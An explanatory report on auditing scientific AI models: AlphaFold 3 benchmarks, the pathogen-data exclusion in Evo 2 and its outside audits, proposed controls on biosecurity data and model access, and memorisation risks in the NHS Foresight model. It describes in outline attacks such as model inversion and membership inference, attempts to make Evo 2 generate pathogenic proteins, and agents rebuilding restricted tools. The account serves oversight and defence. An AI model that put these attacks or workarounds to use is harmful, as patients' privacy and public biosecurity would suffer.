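AlphaFold 3 did better in a test from San Francisco. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (Kim, Correy and colleagues, 2026) drew on the team's own unpublished structures of 551 ligands bound to Mac1, part of a coronavirus protein. Two of the researchers, Brian Shoichet and James Fraser, had also written the open letter. On the 489 structures clear enough to use, AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 were right about 70% of the time, compared with 53% for Boltz-2, a successor to Boltz-1, and 40% for a docking program. AlphaFold 3 did no worse on ligands chemically unlike those in its training data.

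This result and the Basel study's seem to conflict because the two groups measured similarity differently. Kim and colleagues compared the ligands' chemical structures, while Škrinjar and colleagues also compared how the ligands sat in the pocket, which can be familiar even when the molecule is new. Databases held up to 326 of the San Francisco group's Mac1 structures before the models' training cut-offs, and most of the new ligands belonged to four chemical families. The models did badly when the protein changed shape. In 20 of the structures, a loop of Mac1 had swung open, and AlphaFold 3 predicted none of them.

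Kim and colleagues also asked whether the models could distinguish molecules that bind from those that do not. They used 2,340 molecules that earlier projects had tested in the laboratory against three other proteins. The table gives the chance, in per cent, that a method scores a randomly chosen binder above a randomly chosen non-binder, which would be 50 for guessing.

| Protein | AlphaFold 3 confidence | Boltz-2 predicted binding strength | Docking score |
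|---|---|---|---|
| Sigma-2 receptor | 56.1 | 83.8 | 78.8 |
| AmpC β-lactamase | 60.5 | 68.1 | 76.5 |
| Dopamine D4 receptor | 46.4 | About 71 | About 71 |

DeepMind did not design its confidence score for this purpose, and docking had an advantage because earlier researchers had used it to choose the molecules. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a confident prediction as evidence that a drug will bind. At ten predictions a day, the original server would have taken 234 days to process these molecules, assuming it accepted them.

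Benchmark results on other kinds of molecule are mixed. *The LiPP Benchmark Set for Modeling Lipid–Protein Complexes* found that AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 placed unfamiliar lipids more accurately than docking, but that most AI methods did worse than AutoDock Vina when predictions also had to be physically possible. *Molecular docking versus co-folding for protein–peptide pose prediction* found that every co-folding model tested did substantially worse on complexes that did not duplicate its training data.

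### Whether a rebuild can stand in for the original

An audit of a rebuild is good evidence about faults that come from the shared design and the public training data. The loss of accuracy on unfamiliar complexes is one of these, since it appeared in all four models in the Basel study.

Testing a rebuild gives weaker evidence about AlphaFold 3's individual predictions. When Masters and colleagues changed a sugar step by step so that it should no longer fit its binding pocket, Chai-1 moved it out after the first change, AlphaFold 3 moved it out more gradually, and Boltz-1 still placed it close to the original site at the end. The confidence cut-off that best separated right from wrong predictions was 0.75 for Chai-1, 0.92 for AlphaFold 3 and 0.99 for Protenix, so a cut-off chosen for one model would mislead users of another. Researchers know where the rebuilds and the original agree only because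 they could test both.

The rebuilds also allow experiments that DeepMind's release does not. Boltz-2 was trained on over 25,000 more database entries than Boltz-1, yet showed no clear improvement on unfamiliar complexes. Boltz-1x, which steers its predictions with physical rules, fixed most of the impossible structures but was no more accurate. These results suggest that neither a modest amount of extra data nor a physical correction at the end will solve the problem.

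### The closed successor

On 10 February 2026 Isomorphic Labs announced IsoDDE, a drug-design system that it has not released. According to Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, the company claims in a 27-page report that IsoDDE predicts binding strength better than Boltz-2 or physics-based methods. Mohammed AlQuraishi, who works on open versions of AlphaFold, was especially impressed by its accuracy on molecules very different from its training data, where the Basel study had found AlphaFold 3 weak. AlQuraishi added that "we know nothing of the details". The company's president, Max Jaderberg, said it had no plans to reveal them.

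Deep Origin (2026), a competitor that says it had reached the same level earlier, noted that Isomorphic reported results on the Basel group's benchmark. An outside benchmark makes the claim easier to interpret, and anyone can recompute the score if a company publishes its predicted structures. But every answer in that benchmark was already public, and outsiders cannot confirm that a closed model never trained on those answers or on private structures that closely resemble them. Isomorphic has also developed other versions of IsoDDE for work with its partners, so even a verified score might not describe the version used to design those partners' drugs.

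A blind test would avoid most of this without releasing the weights. Kim and colleagues could have sent Isomorphic their protein sequence and 489 ligands before publishing the structures, then scored the predictions it returned. CASP, a long-running public contest in structure prediction, works this way, and pharmaceutical companies supplied unpublished complexes for its sixteenth round. However, Škrinjar and colleagues note that there were few of these complexes, that very similar structures were already public, and that most of the relevant AI methods did not take part. A blind test would also not show why a prediction failed.

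### Whether compulsory release would stop companies building

Investors value exclusive models. Isomorphic Labs raised $2.1 billion in May 2026, and its announcement stressed its proprietary technology. The company would probably have raised less, and might have built less, if a law had required it to give its weights to competitors. A journal's rule is much weaker than such a law, because a company can publish elsewhere, as Isomorphic did with IsoDDE. Strict journals might therefore get fewer papers from companies, and scientists would then lose the kind of description that made the rebuilds possible.

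AlphaFold's history gives less support to the claim that any release destroys the incentive. DeepMind built AlphaFold 3 after releasing AlphaFold 2, and Isomorphic raised its $2.1 billion after academics had received AlphaFold 3's weights and competitors had received the rebuilds. Boltz-2 came from a university group that released its work openly. This does not prove that companies would invest as much if release were compulsory, because DeepMind chose what to release and kept the commercial rights.

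For auditing, the academic release achieved most of what the people who wrote the letter wanted. University scientists ran all three of the main tests and published unflattering results. They could also have run the tests through a server that accepted any molecule in large batches, but DeepMind's 2024 server did not. Because of the six-month delay, scientists had to decide whether to rely on the model before anyone outside DeepMind could test its main claim about drugs. DeepMind could have partly avoided this by giving the reviewers private access.

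The academic restriction also excludes scientists at drug companies, whose large collections of unpublished structures would help them test the model on unfamiliar molecules. A licence could let them use the weights for testing but not for designing drugs, although DeepMind would find it hard to check which they were doing.

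## Evo 2 and the pathogen data left out of it

DeepMind withheld AlphaFold 3's code and weights for six months. By contrast, the Arc Institute, a non-profit laboratory in Palo Alto, released the weights, code and training data for Evo 2, a model of DNA, in February 2025. To make the release safer, it had left the genomes of viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of the training data.

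### A model that predicts DNA

DNA is a long sequence built from four chemical letters, called nucleotides. Evo 2 learned to predict the next letter in a sequence, much as a language model predicts the next word. It trained on 9.3 trillion letters, and according to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025), most of them came from more than 128,000 genomes, including those of bacteria, plants and humans. Training took several months on over 2,000 NVIDIA H100 chips.

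A model that predicts DNA can also assess mutations. Evolution tends to remove harmful changes, so a mutation is more likely to be harmful if the model assigns the mutated sequence a much lower probability than the original. On BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, Evo 2 was over 90% accurate at separating harmless mutations from potentially harmful ones. It can also generate new DNA, up to the length of a simple bacterium's genome.

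*Nature* published the paper on the model, *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, on 4 March 2026. The model's weights, training code, inference code and training set (OpenGenome2) are public, so Evo 2 is about as open as Olmo.

Arc said it excluded the data because of ethical and safety risks. A model that can write genomes might help someone design or alter a dangerous virus. The first announcement referred to pathogens in general. Arc's account a year later specified viruses that infect eukaryotes, organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals and plants. The training data still included viruses that infect only bacteria. Anyone can search OpenGenome2 to see what Arc left out, although, as with Olmo, nobody can prove that the published data are exactly the data used.

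Arc Institute's *Evo 2* (2026) reports that excluding the pathogen data made the model worse at predicting human viruses. When testers tried to make the model produce pathogenic viral proteins, the results were "effectively random". Arc accepts that more capable models will need further safety work.

### What others have done with it

By March 2026, Arc had counted more than 88,000 downloads from the code-sharing site GitHub and over 100,000 from Hugging Face, plus more than 48,000 downloads of the training data. These figures probably overstate the number of users, since one person or automated program can download the same file many times.

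In later work, Zhu and colleagues found that Evo 2's scores for variants of APOE, a gene linked to Alzheimer's disease, reflected how much each variant might add to a person's risk. Jiang and colleagues tested the model on farm animals, using a measure on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. Evo 2 scored 0.921 at first, but 0.844 when they compared only mutations of the same type, so part of the first score probably came from telling mutation types apart.

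Both groups could have used a hosted version that returned the model's scores. Fang and colleagues needed the weights because they compressed Evo 2 into a much smaller model for studying how DNA folds. The compression cut the time and memory required by a factor of 500.

Outsiders have also questioned how Arc tested the model. *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* objects that many tests of Evo 2's generated DNA may measure recall of similar sequences in its training data, and that nobody had yet made one of the generated genomes in a laboratory. Arc's researchers have since answered the second objection by making viruses that infect only bacteria, with 16 of 285 designs working. This doesn't resolve the objection about recall, but outsiders can investigate it because they have the training data.

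### Two audits of the exclusion

In May 2025, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues wrote in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* that no third party had yet published a biosecurity assessment of a model trained on biological sequences or structures. Two assessments of Evo 2 appeared later that year: *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* in October, eight months after Evo 2's release, and *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, by Black, Hanke and colleagues, on 24 November. Both found that excluding pathogen data was only partly effective.

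The October paper says that its results do not show a real-world threat, because the abilities it measured were still limited. The audits are therefore evidence about a type of safeguard, and they do not show that Evo 2 is dangerous now.

Outsiders could test the safeguard because Arc had published the weights. Other developers who planned to rely on the same safeguard now have a reason to test it first.

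But a weak safeguard also matters more in an open model, because Arc cannot fix the copies of Evo 2 that people already have. The audits came too late to affect the model's release.

Arc could have avoided this by privately giving a few vetted outsiders the weights, asking them to test the exclusion, and then deciding what to publish. That access would have been enough to produce the finding. Arc did more than most developers, since it ran its own safety tests and a Stanford laboratory helped with the precautions. But an outside test before release would have been more useful to Arc than one nine months later.

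### When readers cannot check the audit

Black and colleagues redacted some details of their methods and offer their code only on reasonable request, because they were concerned that a full account could help someone misuse the model. That is a sound reason, but it means readers cannot check this audit the way Juelsholt checked MatterGen's X-ray data.

The auditors' other work is a further reason to have the audit checked. Two of the six, Tina Hernandez-Boussard and Jaspreet Pannu, also co-wrote the Evo 2 paper, so the audit was not fully independent of the developer. All six later co-wrote a proposal to restrict access to pathogen data that cites the audit as evidence. Helping to write the Evo 2 paper might make an auditor too lenient, while favoring restrictions might make one too severe. Nothing suggests that either affected the result, but the usual way to address such doubts is to let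 researchers with no such ties repeat the work.

Readers can still rely on the general conclusion, because another group reached it separately, but they have less reason to trust any estimate of the problem's size. The general conclusion is enough for a developer deciding whether to test its own safeguard. A government deciding whether to restrict a whole class of data needs to know how large the problem is, and should have its own experts examine the full methods first.

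Evo 2's openness makes up for some of the secrecy. A qualified team without the withheld code can design its own test and run it on the same model. With a closed model, the developer would have to agree to a second test.

Withholding details has become common in this field. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a set of 107 tests of how AI agents handle biosecurity risks, has published only two paired examples and restricts access to the full set. Withheld work can also be defensive. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) uses Evo 2 to look for signs of danger in mixed DNA samples, and its code and data are available only to people its developers approve.

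Access on request is flawed because the people whose work needs checking choose who checks it. Microsoft took a better approach with a study of the software that companies use to screen orders for synthetic DNA. It worked with a separate organisation, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, to set up tiered access to the sensitive data and tools. Auditors could similarly leave their complete methods with an outside body that lets qualified people repeat the work.

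### A survey of 1,196 models

Few biological AI models have any safeguards for outsiders to test. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covered 1,196 models released since September 2024 and found documented safeguards in 3.2% of them. Over half of the models with safeguards were frontier language models, the most capable general-purpose systems, and 95% of all the frontier language models had safeguards. Only 1.4% of the other models did, or about 17 models. For roughly a third of those 17, the developers had left dangerous sequences out of the training data, as Evo 2's developers did.

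Epoch AI found the models by searching three academic databases, which returned about 34,000 papers. One language model screened the titles and abstracts and then the full texts. Another extracted details of each model, including its safeguards. Researchers reviewed 72 prominent models by hand and checked every entry that reported a safeguard.

This method is better at removing false reports of safeguards than at finding missed ones, because nobody checked most of the entries that listed no safeguards. It would also miss any safeguard that a developer never described in a paper. The true figure may therefore be somewhat higher, though probably still very low.

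Most biological models have little potential for misuse, which makes a low figure less alarming. A program that predicts whether two proteins stick together, for example, may need no safeguards. The share of riskier models that have safeguards would be more useful, but Epoch AI does not report it, and it did not test whether the safeguards work. Outsiders cannot easily calculate that share because Epoch AI removed the safeguard entries from the public database and gives them only to people with a legitimate interest.

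Developers also seldom look for risks before release. Only 3% of the models, including Evo 2, had a documented risk assessment or a test for dangerous abilities. Among developers, 46% shared their training data and 23% released weights. Fewer than 4% of the models were available only through a hosted interface, where a developer can monitor use.

In *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, Hanke, Rath and colleagues (2026) found no binding rules anywhere against the misuse of biological AI models as of June 2026. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report biological models trained with more than a set amount of computation, but the next administration revoked it in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act exempts models used only for scientific research. Hanke, Rath and colleagues add that developers choose safeguards case by case, and that nobody outside tests them.

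### Five levels for pathogen data

One proposed remedy is to control data that could teach a model something dangerous. After a conference in 2025, more than 100 researchers endorsed a call for such controls. A smaller group then worked out a scheme in *Science*. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) proposes restricting a narrow set of pathogen data and keeping nearly all other biological data open. The companion paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), defines five Biosecurity Data Levels.

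| Level | Data covered | Main conditions of access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost all biological data | None |
| 1 | Data that could teach a model the general patterns of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with a record of users and limits on bulk downloads |
| 2 | Data on the behaviour of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, such as which species they infect | Accredited identity, security keys, hidden marks that identify leaked copies |
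| 3 | Data on how viruses likely to infect humans spread, cause disease or resist immunity and treatment | Approval of the intended use, and work inside a secure computing environment |
| 4 | Data on altered or variant viruses that are more dangerous than known natural strains and could cause human pandemics | Advance screening and the strictest monitoring, also inside a secure environment |

In a secure environment of this kind, approved scientists run their code where the data is held. They cannot take the data away, and staff check the results before releasing them. England's OpenSAFELY already works this way to protect the privacy of health records. Privacy is also the main obstacle to releasing Foresight, a model trained on patient records.

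The levels are based on the idea that a model's abilities depend on its training data. Evo 2 supports this, since it did worse on human viruses after the exclusion, and so does ESM3, a protein model whose open version also left out viral data. But Bloomfield and colleagues had to guess how much each type of data contributes. They call the levels hypotheses and accept that they would need to redraw them if models learned dangerous abilities from data in the lower levels.

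Some of the protections are also unfinished. Hidden marks may be lost when the data is edited, and automatic monitoring would need a record of normal behaviour to avoid flagging honest users.

If the scheme worked, it could make open models safer to release, because people who downloaded the weights would find it hard to get the most dangerous data. The exception would be models trained on those data inside a secure environment. Scientists could not take the weights out, so an auditor would have to test the model there.

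### Four risk levels for models

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, has proposed controls on the models themselves. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) sorts models into four risk levels and allows wider access to a hosted version than to the model files. OpenAI similarly releases its gpt-oss models openly but restricts access to GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology.

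| Risk level | Who may download the full model | Who may use a hosted version |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that requires it | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use it |

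To count as identifiable and legitimate, a user would need little more than a working email address and a connection to a relevant institution or group. A user who also had to give a reason might show identity documents and evidence of scientific work. For a specific project, the developer would check the plans and might ask for proof of funding or call one of the user's colleagues. Companies that make synthetic DNA already run similar checks on their customers.

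Carter and Butchello's example of a level 2 model is a large, general model of protein or genome sequences that nobody has validated in experiments. Evo 2 resembled this when Arc released it. Under the framework's rules for level 2, Arc could have offered a hosted version to everyone but would have had to check each person who wanted the weights. Only level 1 models could be released the way Evo 2 was. Evo 2's designs have since worked in the laboratory, which the framework treats as a reason for a higher rating.

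Carter and Butchello argue that a hosted model can reach more people than a public download. Evo 2's largest version has 40 billion weights, and many biologists lack the hardware or the programming skills to run it. Some hosted services also let users fine-tune a model without seeing its weights.

### Who would decide

Bloomfield and colleagues want the United States Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board of scientists, lawyers and ethicists. Researchers would use the board's rules to classify their data before collecting it, and a local or regional committee would review the decision by a fixed deadline. The board would handle the most worrying experiments itself. Scientists could appeal to an independent body, and the rules would cover companies as well as universities.

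These details are meant to address past failures. At the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, committees control access to human genetic data. Scientists have complained that the committees can take months to decide, that some decisions seem arbitrary, and that appeals are difficult or impossible. A funder may also be too close to the scientists it supports to judge their work objectively. The proposed board would be an improvement, but Congress has not created it.

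Carter and Butchello leave the rating of a model to its developer, who can start sooner but has an interest in a low rating, because it allows an open release, which brings users and citations. Many developers also lack the expertise to assess the risk. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), whose author sits on university promotion committees, adds that these committees have only recently learned to reward open software and may give no credit for a restricted release. Most of the models in Epoch AI's survey come from universities, few of which have the money to run a hosted service for years.

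Hanke and colleagues would move the decision ahead of training. If developers expected a model to have a dangerous ability, or planned to train it on data from levels 1 to 4, a review would weigh its risks against its benefits. This would catch problems while they were still easy to fix, but it would depend at first on lead scientists reporting their own projects, which could delay their work or lose them funding.

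### Data that are already public

Neither proposal can withdraw what is already online. The data levels would apply only to new data, and Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* gives this as a reason supporters want to act soon. The scheme would do little to strengthen the safeguard in Evo 2 or any other model already downloaded.

Supporters of the scheme can reply that the most sensitive measurements are expensive and need expert laboratories, so much of the data a future model would need does not exist yet. If they are right, controls on new data could still matter a great deal. But the benefit would come slowly and depend on how well the scheme's designers predict which data will be most useful.

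Managed access to models may also become easier to get round. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that AI coding agents could rebuild parts of some biological tools from published descriptions. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, raises the same general concern about relying on limits to individual tools or datasets.

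### Other countries

American rules would not bind laboratories in other countries, and a dataset posted in one country is available everywhere. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that the scheme will work in the long run only if every country with major biological laboratories adopts something similar. The United States and China together produced most of the models in Epoch AI's survey, so an agreement that excluded either country would leave a large gap.

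Bloomfield and colleagues expect countries to cooperate, as they did on the Human Genome Project. The comparison is not very reassuring, because countries shared data in that project and would have to withhold it in this case. A country that refused might attract researchers restricted elsewhere. Hanke and colleagues warn that slow or inconsistent reviews could push work towards places with weaker oversight, which might increase the overall risk.

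Any developer can adopt the managed-access framework without a treaty. But adoption is voluntary, and a developer gains little by following the framework if a similar model is free to download from another country. The framework also depends on licences that forbid users to pass on the riskier models, and these licences would be hard to enforce against anonymous users abroad.

### What defensive research would lose

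People who develop vaccines or watch for outbreaks need some of the same data and abilities that worry biosecurity experts. Evo 2 is already less useful to them for studying human viruses, which it predicts badly because pathogen data was excluded. Restrictions on data or models would add paperwork and delay, even for scientists who eventually got permission.

The delay would matter most at the start of an epidemic. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a post from the University of Virginia, applies the data levels to January 2020. Scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January, and laboratories were soon studying how the virus enters human cells. Moderna and BioNTech used such data to choose vaccine designs before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of this research might have fallen into levels 3 and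 4.

The scheme would lift restrictions on pathogens that are causing a significant outbreak. The post objects that officials would have had to use this exception before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was, possibly through a committee that had not yet met. An automatic exception, triggered by the first reports of a new human disease and reviewed later, would reduce the delay, but it would also release data when the risk was hardest to judge.

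The lowest restricted level would burden scientists less. They already register with an institutional email address and accept terms of use to get data from GISAID, a large database of influenza and coronavirus sequences. Epoch AI found 38 models trained on GISAID data, so registration has not stopped people from building models. The strongest objections apply to levels 3 and 4, where scientists would need approval for each use.

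### Auditors outside the vetted circle

Many of the people who found faults in other scientific systems would have had trouble with these checks. An anonymous X user who helped expose the false speedups of Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer might have had no institution to name. Juelsholt could have named one, but to get access to a model at the highest level he would have needed approved plans for a specific project, and auditors often don't know what they are looking for until they have the files.

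Such checks also tend to favour people at rich, well-known institutions. Several of the experts Carter and Butchello interviewed worried about scientists in poorer countries and at new organisations, and one wanted a person, not software, to judge unusual applications. Carter and Butchello ask developers to accept peer review and attempts to reproduce results as legitimate reasons for access whenever possible, which would help critics with university posts more than those without.

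A developer who controls access can also reject a critic and cite caution as the reason. Under the data scheme, a rejected scientist could appeal to a neutral body, and developers who restrict their models could offer the same right. Auditors would also need protection after gaining access. Staff at a secure environment would check results before release, and they should be able to remove dangerous details, but the developer should not be able to use that check to suppress embarrassing findings.

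## Foresight, a model trained on patient records

The Arc Institute could publish Evo 2's training data because it had left out the genomes it considered dangerous. That approach would not work for Foresight, a model that predicts a patient's future health, because its developers trained it on the medical records of most people in England. NHS England, which runs the health service there, keeps the records and the model in its Secure Data Environment. No outsider appears to have tested the model.

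### What Foresight predicts

A coded medical record is a list of events, such as a diagnosis, an operation or a new prescription. Foresight learned to predict the next event from the earlier ones. *Foresight-SDE*, a poster by the developers, reports 51 million patients and 13 billion events, or about 255 events per patient. The public announcements instead give 57 million, which King's College London describes as the number of people living in England whose data the environment covers.

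Researchers at University College London and King's College London built Foresight. They trained the first version on the records of 1.5 million patients at King's College Hospital, according to the developers' slides, *UK AI 2025* (2025). Ball (2025) reported in *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients* that the national version used Meta's Llama 2. Amazon's cloud business and the software company Databricks supported the computing, but according to the slides, industry partners could not access the data or the model.

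The stated purpose was to predict how Covid-19 would affect patients. One of the researchers, Chris Tomlinson, told The Independent that the team was also testing whether Foresight could predict hospitalisation or death within a year and the onset of more than 1,000 conditions. Such predictions could help doctors offer preventive care earlier and hospitals plan for demand.

### The doctors' objection

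The developers announced the national model on 7 May 2025. Its training data included records that general practitioners (GPs) had supplied for Covid-19 research. Under UK law, each GP practice controls its patients' records and is accountable for how it shares them (Ali, 2026, *Data sovereignty and stewardship*).

Later that month a joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners wrote to NHS England to question whether the project was lawful, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Major AI project paused over patient data concerns*. The two bodies said they had not known that anyone was using the Covid-19 data to train an AI model. They asked NHS England to stop processing the data and to refer itself to the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator. NHS England told the doctors' magazine Pulse that patient privacy was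 central to the project and strict controls were in place, but agreed to pause it while its data protection officer carried out a review (Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*). The minutes of its data advisory group for 5 June, NHS England's *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* (2025), confirm the pause and record that researchers could not start new projects under the same agreement.

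The campaign group medConfidential complained to the regulator, the ICO, in July. Its *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025) argues that Foresight went ahead under an agreement made for Covid-19 research in 2020, without the separate review that projects using GP data were supposed to have. medConfidential could find no discussion of the model in the minutes of the groups responsible for that review. This is one side's account, and the ICO has not published a ruling. The ICO's disclosure log entry *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025) shows that the regulator withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight.

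The doctors objected within weeks of the announcement, and they needed only a description of the training data to do so. The model's weights would not have helped them, because weights contain no record of who gave permission. A full entry in NHS England's public register of data uses could have alerted them before training began.

In July 2026, NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* still described the project as paused. The researchers released a preprint the following month. According to medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), the preprint contains no results from the secure environment, because the team had not requested clearance for any before the pause. If so, the public still has no measurement of the national model's accuracy.

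### Why removing names is not enough

NHS England replaces each patient's name, address, date of birth and NHS number with a code. medConfidential points out that the other fields are unchanged, and gives the example of a woman who has had three children. Her record still shows the dates of her maternity care, even though the children's dates of birth have been removed. There are tens of billions of possible combinations of three dates within 20 years, so hardly any two mothers share the same three. A colleague who knew the children's birthdays could find her record and read every other diagnosis in it.

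The regulator's guidance therefore treats such records as personal data. Publishing only the intervals between events would not help much, since anyone who knows the birthdays can work out the intervals. Blurring or deleting more of the record would protect her better, but it would remove the detail that makes the data useful for prediction. Michael Chapman, NHS England's director of data access, accepted that nobody could be completely certain that a person would not be recognised in such rich data, according to ZME Science.

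The weights could reveal the same information if the model has memorised it. Someone could enter the part of the woman's history that they already know and see which diagnoses the model predicts next. With a downloaded copy, they could repeat this any number of times without anyone noticing. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* (Ong, Struyven and colleagues, 2026) describes two such attacks. In model inversion, an attacker tries to reconstruct sensitive details from the training data. In membership inference, the attacker tries to establish whether a person's record was used. Knowing this could harm a patient if the model was trained at an HIV clinic, but it would reveal little about someone in Foresight's data, which cover most of the country.

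Genomic models raise the same problem, and a person's DNA also reveals information about relatives, who may never have consented. In *Regulating genome language models*, Sokhansanj and Rosen (2025) warn that outsiders could probe released weights to identify people whose genomes were used to train a model. Their example is fictional, and they do not measure how often such an attack would work.

### Measuring what a model remembers

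A model can make a correct prediction about a patient without having memorised that patient's record. If a record lists insulin, any competent model will predict diabetes. Researchers therefore compare the model's predictions for patients in its training data with its predictions for similar patients who were left out. If the model had memorised patients, its predictions would be better for those in the training data.

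In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) did this with models of the same general kind as Foresight. They trained the models on the records of 228,508 patients from MIMIC-IV, a de-identified American hospital dataset, and ran three tests.

They first gave a model up to 400 tokens of a patient's history and had it predict the next 100. Longer histories improved the predictions for both groups, and the predictions for training patients were never more than 0.7 percentage points better.

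The second test used patients with a diagnosis of depression. For each patient, the model received the shortest opening of the record that matched no other patient in the training data, with the diagnosis left out, and wrote 20 continuations. The researchers counted how many mentioned depression, then repeated the test with patients who did not have the diagnosis.

For the third test, they trained another model after adding a random letter, A or B, known as a canary, to the end of every record. Nothing in a patient's medical history can predict the letter, so a model that does better than chance must have memorised something about individual patients. The score is how often the model gives A a higher probability for a random patient with an A than for a random patient with a B.

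| Test | Patients in the training data | Patients left out |
|---|---|---|
| Continuations mentioning depression, patients with the diagnosis | 16.4% | 16.8% |
| Continuations mentioning depression, patients without it | 11.0% | 12.0% |
| Canary score (50% is chance) | 54.9% | 50.0% |
| Canary score, model deliberately overtrained on 1,000 patients | 100% | 50.0% |

The model mentioned depression more often for patients who had it, but the difference was just as large for patients whose records were not in its training data, so it was probably using clinical clues. The canary test, however, found weak memorisation. The test can also detect strong memorisation, as it did in the overtrained model.

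These results are reassuring about that model and those attacks, but they don't settle the question for Foresight. Stibbe and colleagues used a model with 49.5 million weights. medConfidential describes Foresight as a file of several gigabytes, which suggests at least ten times as many weights. More weights make memorisation easier, although Foresight also had far more patients to learn from. A good average result can also hide a few patients with unusual histories whose records the model has memorised, and a release would expose them.

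Developers can reduce the risk with differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any one person's record can change the weights. Ong and colleagues note that such methods usually make the model less accurate.

### Consent

Restrictions on pathogen data are meant to prevent an attack that could harm anyone, whereas a leak from Foresight would harm particular patients, for instance by revealing an abortion or a psychiatric illness to an employer. Those patients told their doctors about their health to get treatment, and using their records for something they did not expect can wrong them even if nothing leaks. A low average risk does not address the objection of a patient who would have refused.

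Consent can also solve the privacy problem, though not the biosecurity one, because patients can agree to share their own records but nobody can accept the risk of a pandemic for everyone else. Delphi-2M, for example, was trained on data from 0.4 million volunteers in UK Biobank. But volunteers tend to be healthier than the general population, so a model trained only on their data may do worse for the patients who need it most.

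The patients whose records trained Foresight had less choice. People who had opted out of sharing their GP records were excluded, but according to ZME Science the opt-out did not cover hospital visits, vaccinations or national registries. After training, no one could remove an individual's record from the model.

Mistrust can also reduce the data available for other research. In September 2026 the health minister James Frith told MPs that about 60,000 more patients had opted out of NHS data sharing in four months, and blamed mistrust of the American software company Palantir (Stanciuc (2026), in *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt*). If people with stigmatised illnesses opt out more often, there will also be less data on those illnesses for training models.

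### Auditing without release

An auditor working inside the secure environment could find most of the faults that a full release would reveal. With both the weights and the records, they could measure accuracy for each age group or region, look for coding errors and, if the developers had kept some patients out of training, run the first two memorisation tests. The canary test would require training a second model. medConfidential, which opposes releasing the model, argues that testing it inside the environment is as practical as building it there was. An auditor there would learn little about how Foresight performs in other countries, and NHS England would decide who could carry out the audit.

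A more restrictive option is for the auditor to send in test code and receive only summary results. At the meeting that recorded Foresight's pause, NHS England's advisory group favoured a similar arrangement for a study of former footballers. It suggested that NHS England link the data itself and first return only statistics about the linkage, not the linked records. Summary results would be enough to show whether Foresight underestimates heart attacks in women, for example, but they would miss faults that nobody had thought to count. Juelsholt noticed the impossible zeros in MatterGen's laboratory results because he could open the file. Secure environments also commonly suppress small numbers to protect patients, so if the model were wrong about four of the six people with a rare disease, the auditor might never see the result.

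Synthetic patients avoid the privacy problem. *Accessed, never disclosed* (2026), an audit of medical AI agents, used only synthetic records containing planted canaries, so the researchers can publish the records along with the results. Auditors could use synthetic patients to look for inconsistencies in Foresight, as Peng and Nair did with power grids. For example, swapping the order of two blood tests taken at the same moment should not change a patient's predicted risk. But synthetic patients cannot show how accurate the model is for real ones. They are also a poor way to find memorised records, because an auditor would need the real data to check a suspiciously specific prediction.

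Testing on another health system's patients is the best way to find out whether a model works beyond the data it learned from. Ong and colleagues found that a model trained on healthy eyes to outline blood vessels in eye scans did much worse on eyes with macular degeneration. Testing on outside patients can't detect memorised records, since none of those patients were in the training data, and it may not explain a drop in accuracy.

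The best-known example concerns a closed model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, an American supplier of medical records software, had sold it to hundreds of hospitals. In 2021 Wong and colleagues reported in *JAMA Internal Medicine* how it had performed in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 63% of the time, compared with the 76 to 83% implied by Epic's own figures. At the alert threshold the researchers used, it missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts in 18% of all stays. Epic replied that hospitals had to tune the model before using it. The researchers needed only the model's scores and their own patients' records, so any hospital that had bought the software could have made the same comparison.

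Foresight is harder to test this way because its training data covers nearly every patient in England. Auditors could use events recorded after the training data ended, or patients from Scotland, Wales or abroad. Records from outside England would have to enter NHS England's environment, which their owners might refuse to allow, or a copy of the weights would have to go to a secure environment elsewhere. According to medConfidential, as of July 2025 NHS England had refused every request to take the model out of its environment.

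## OpenAI's open gpt-oss and restricted GPT-Rosalind

NHS England has kept Foresight inside one secure environment, while OpenAI has set different levels of access for different models. In August 2025 it published the weights of gpt-oss, a general language model that anyone can download. In April 2026 it launched GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences model that only approved organisations may use. OpenAI also lets invited testers examine some of its models before release, and in autumn 2026 testers found a weakness that no member of the public could have seen.

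### The worst case for gpt-oss

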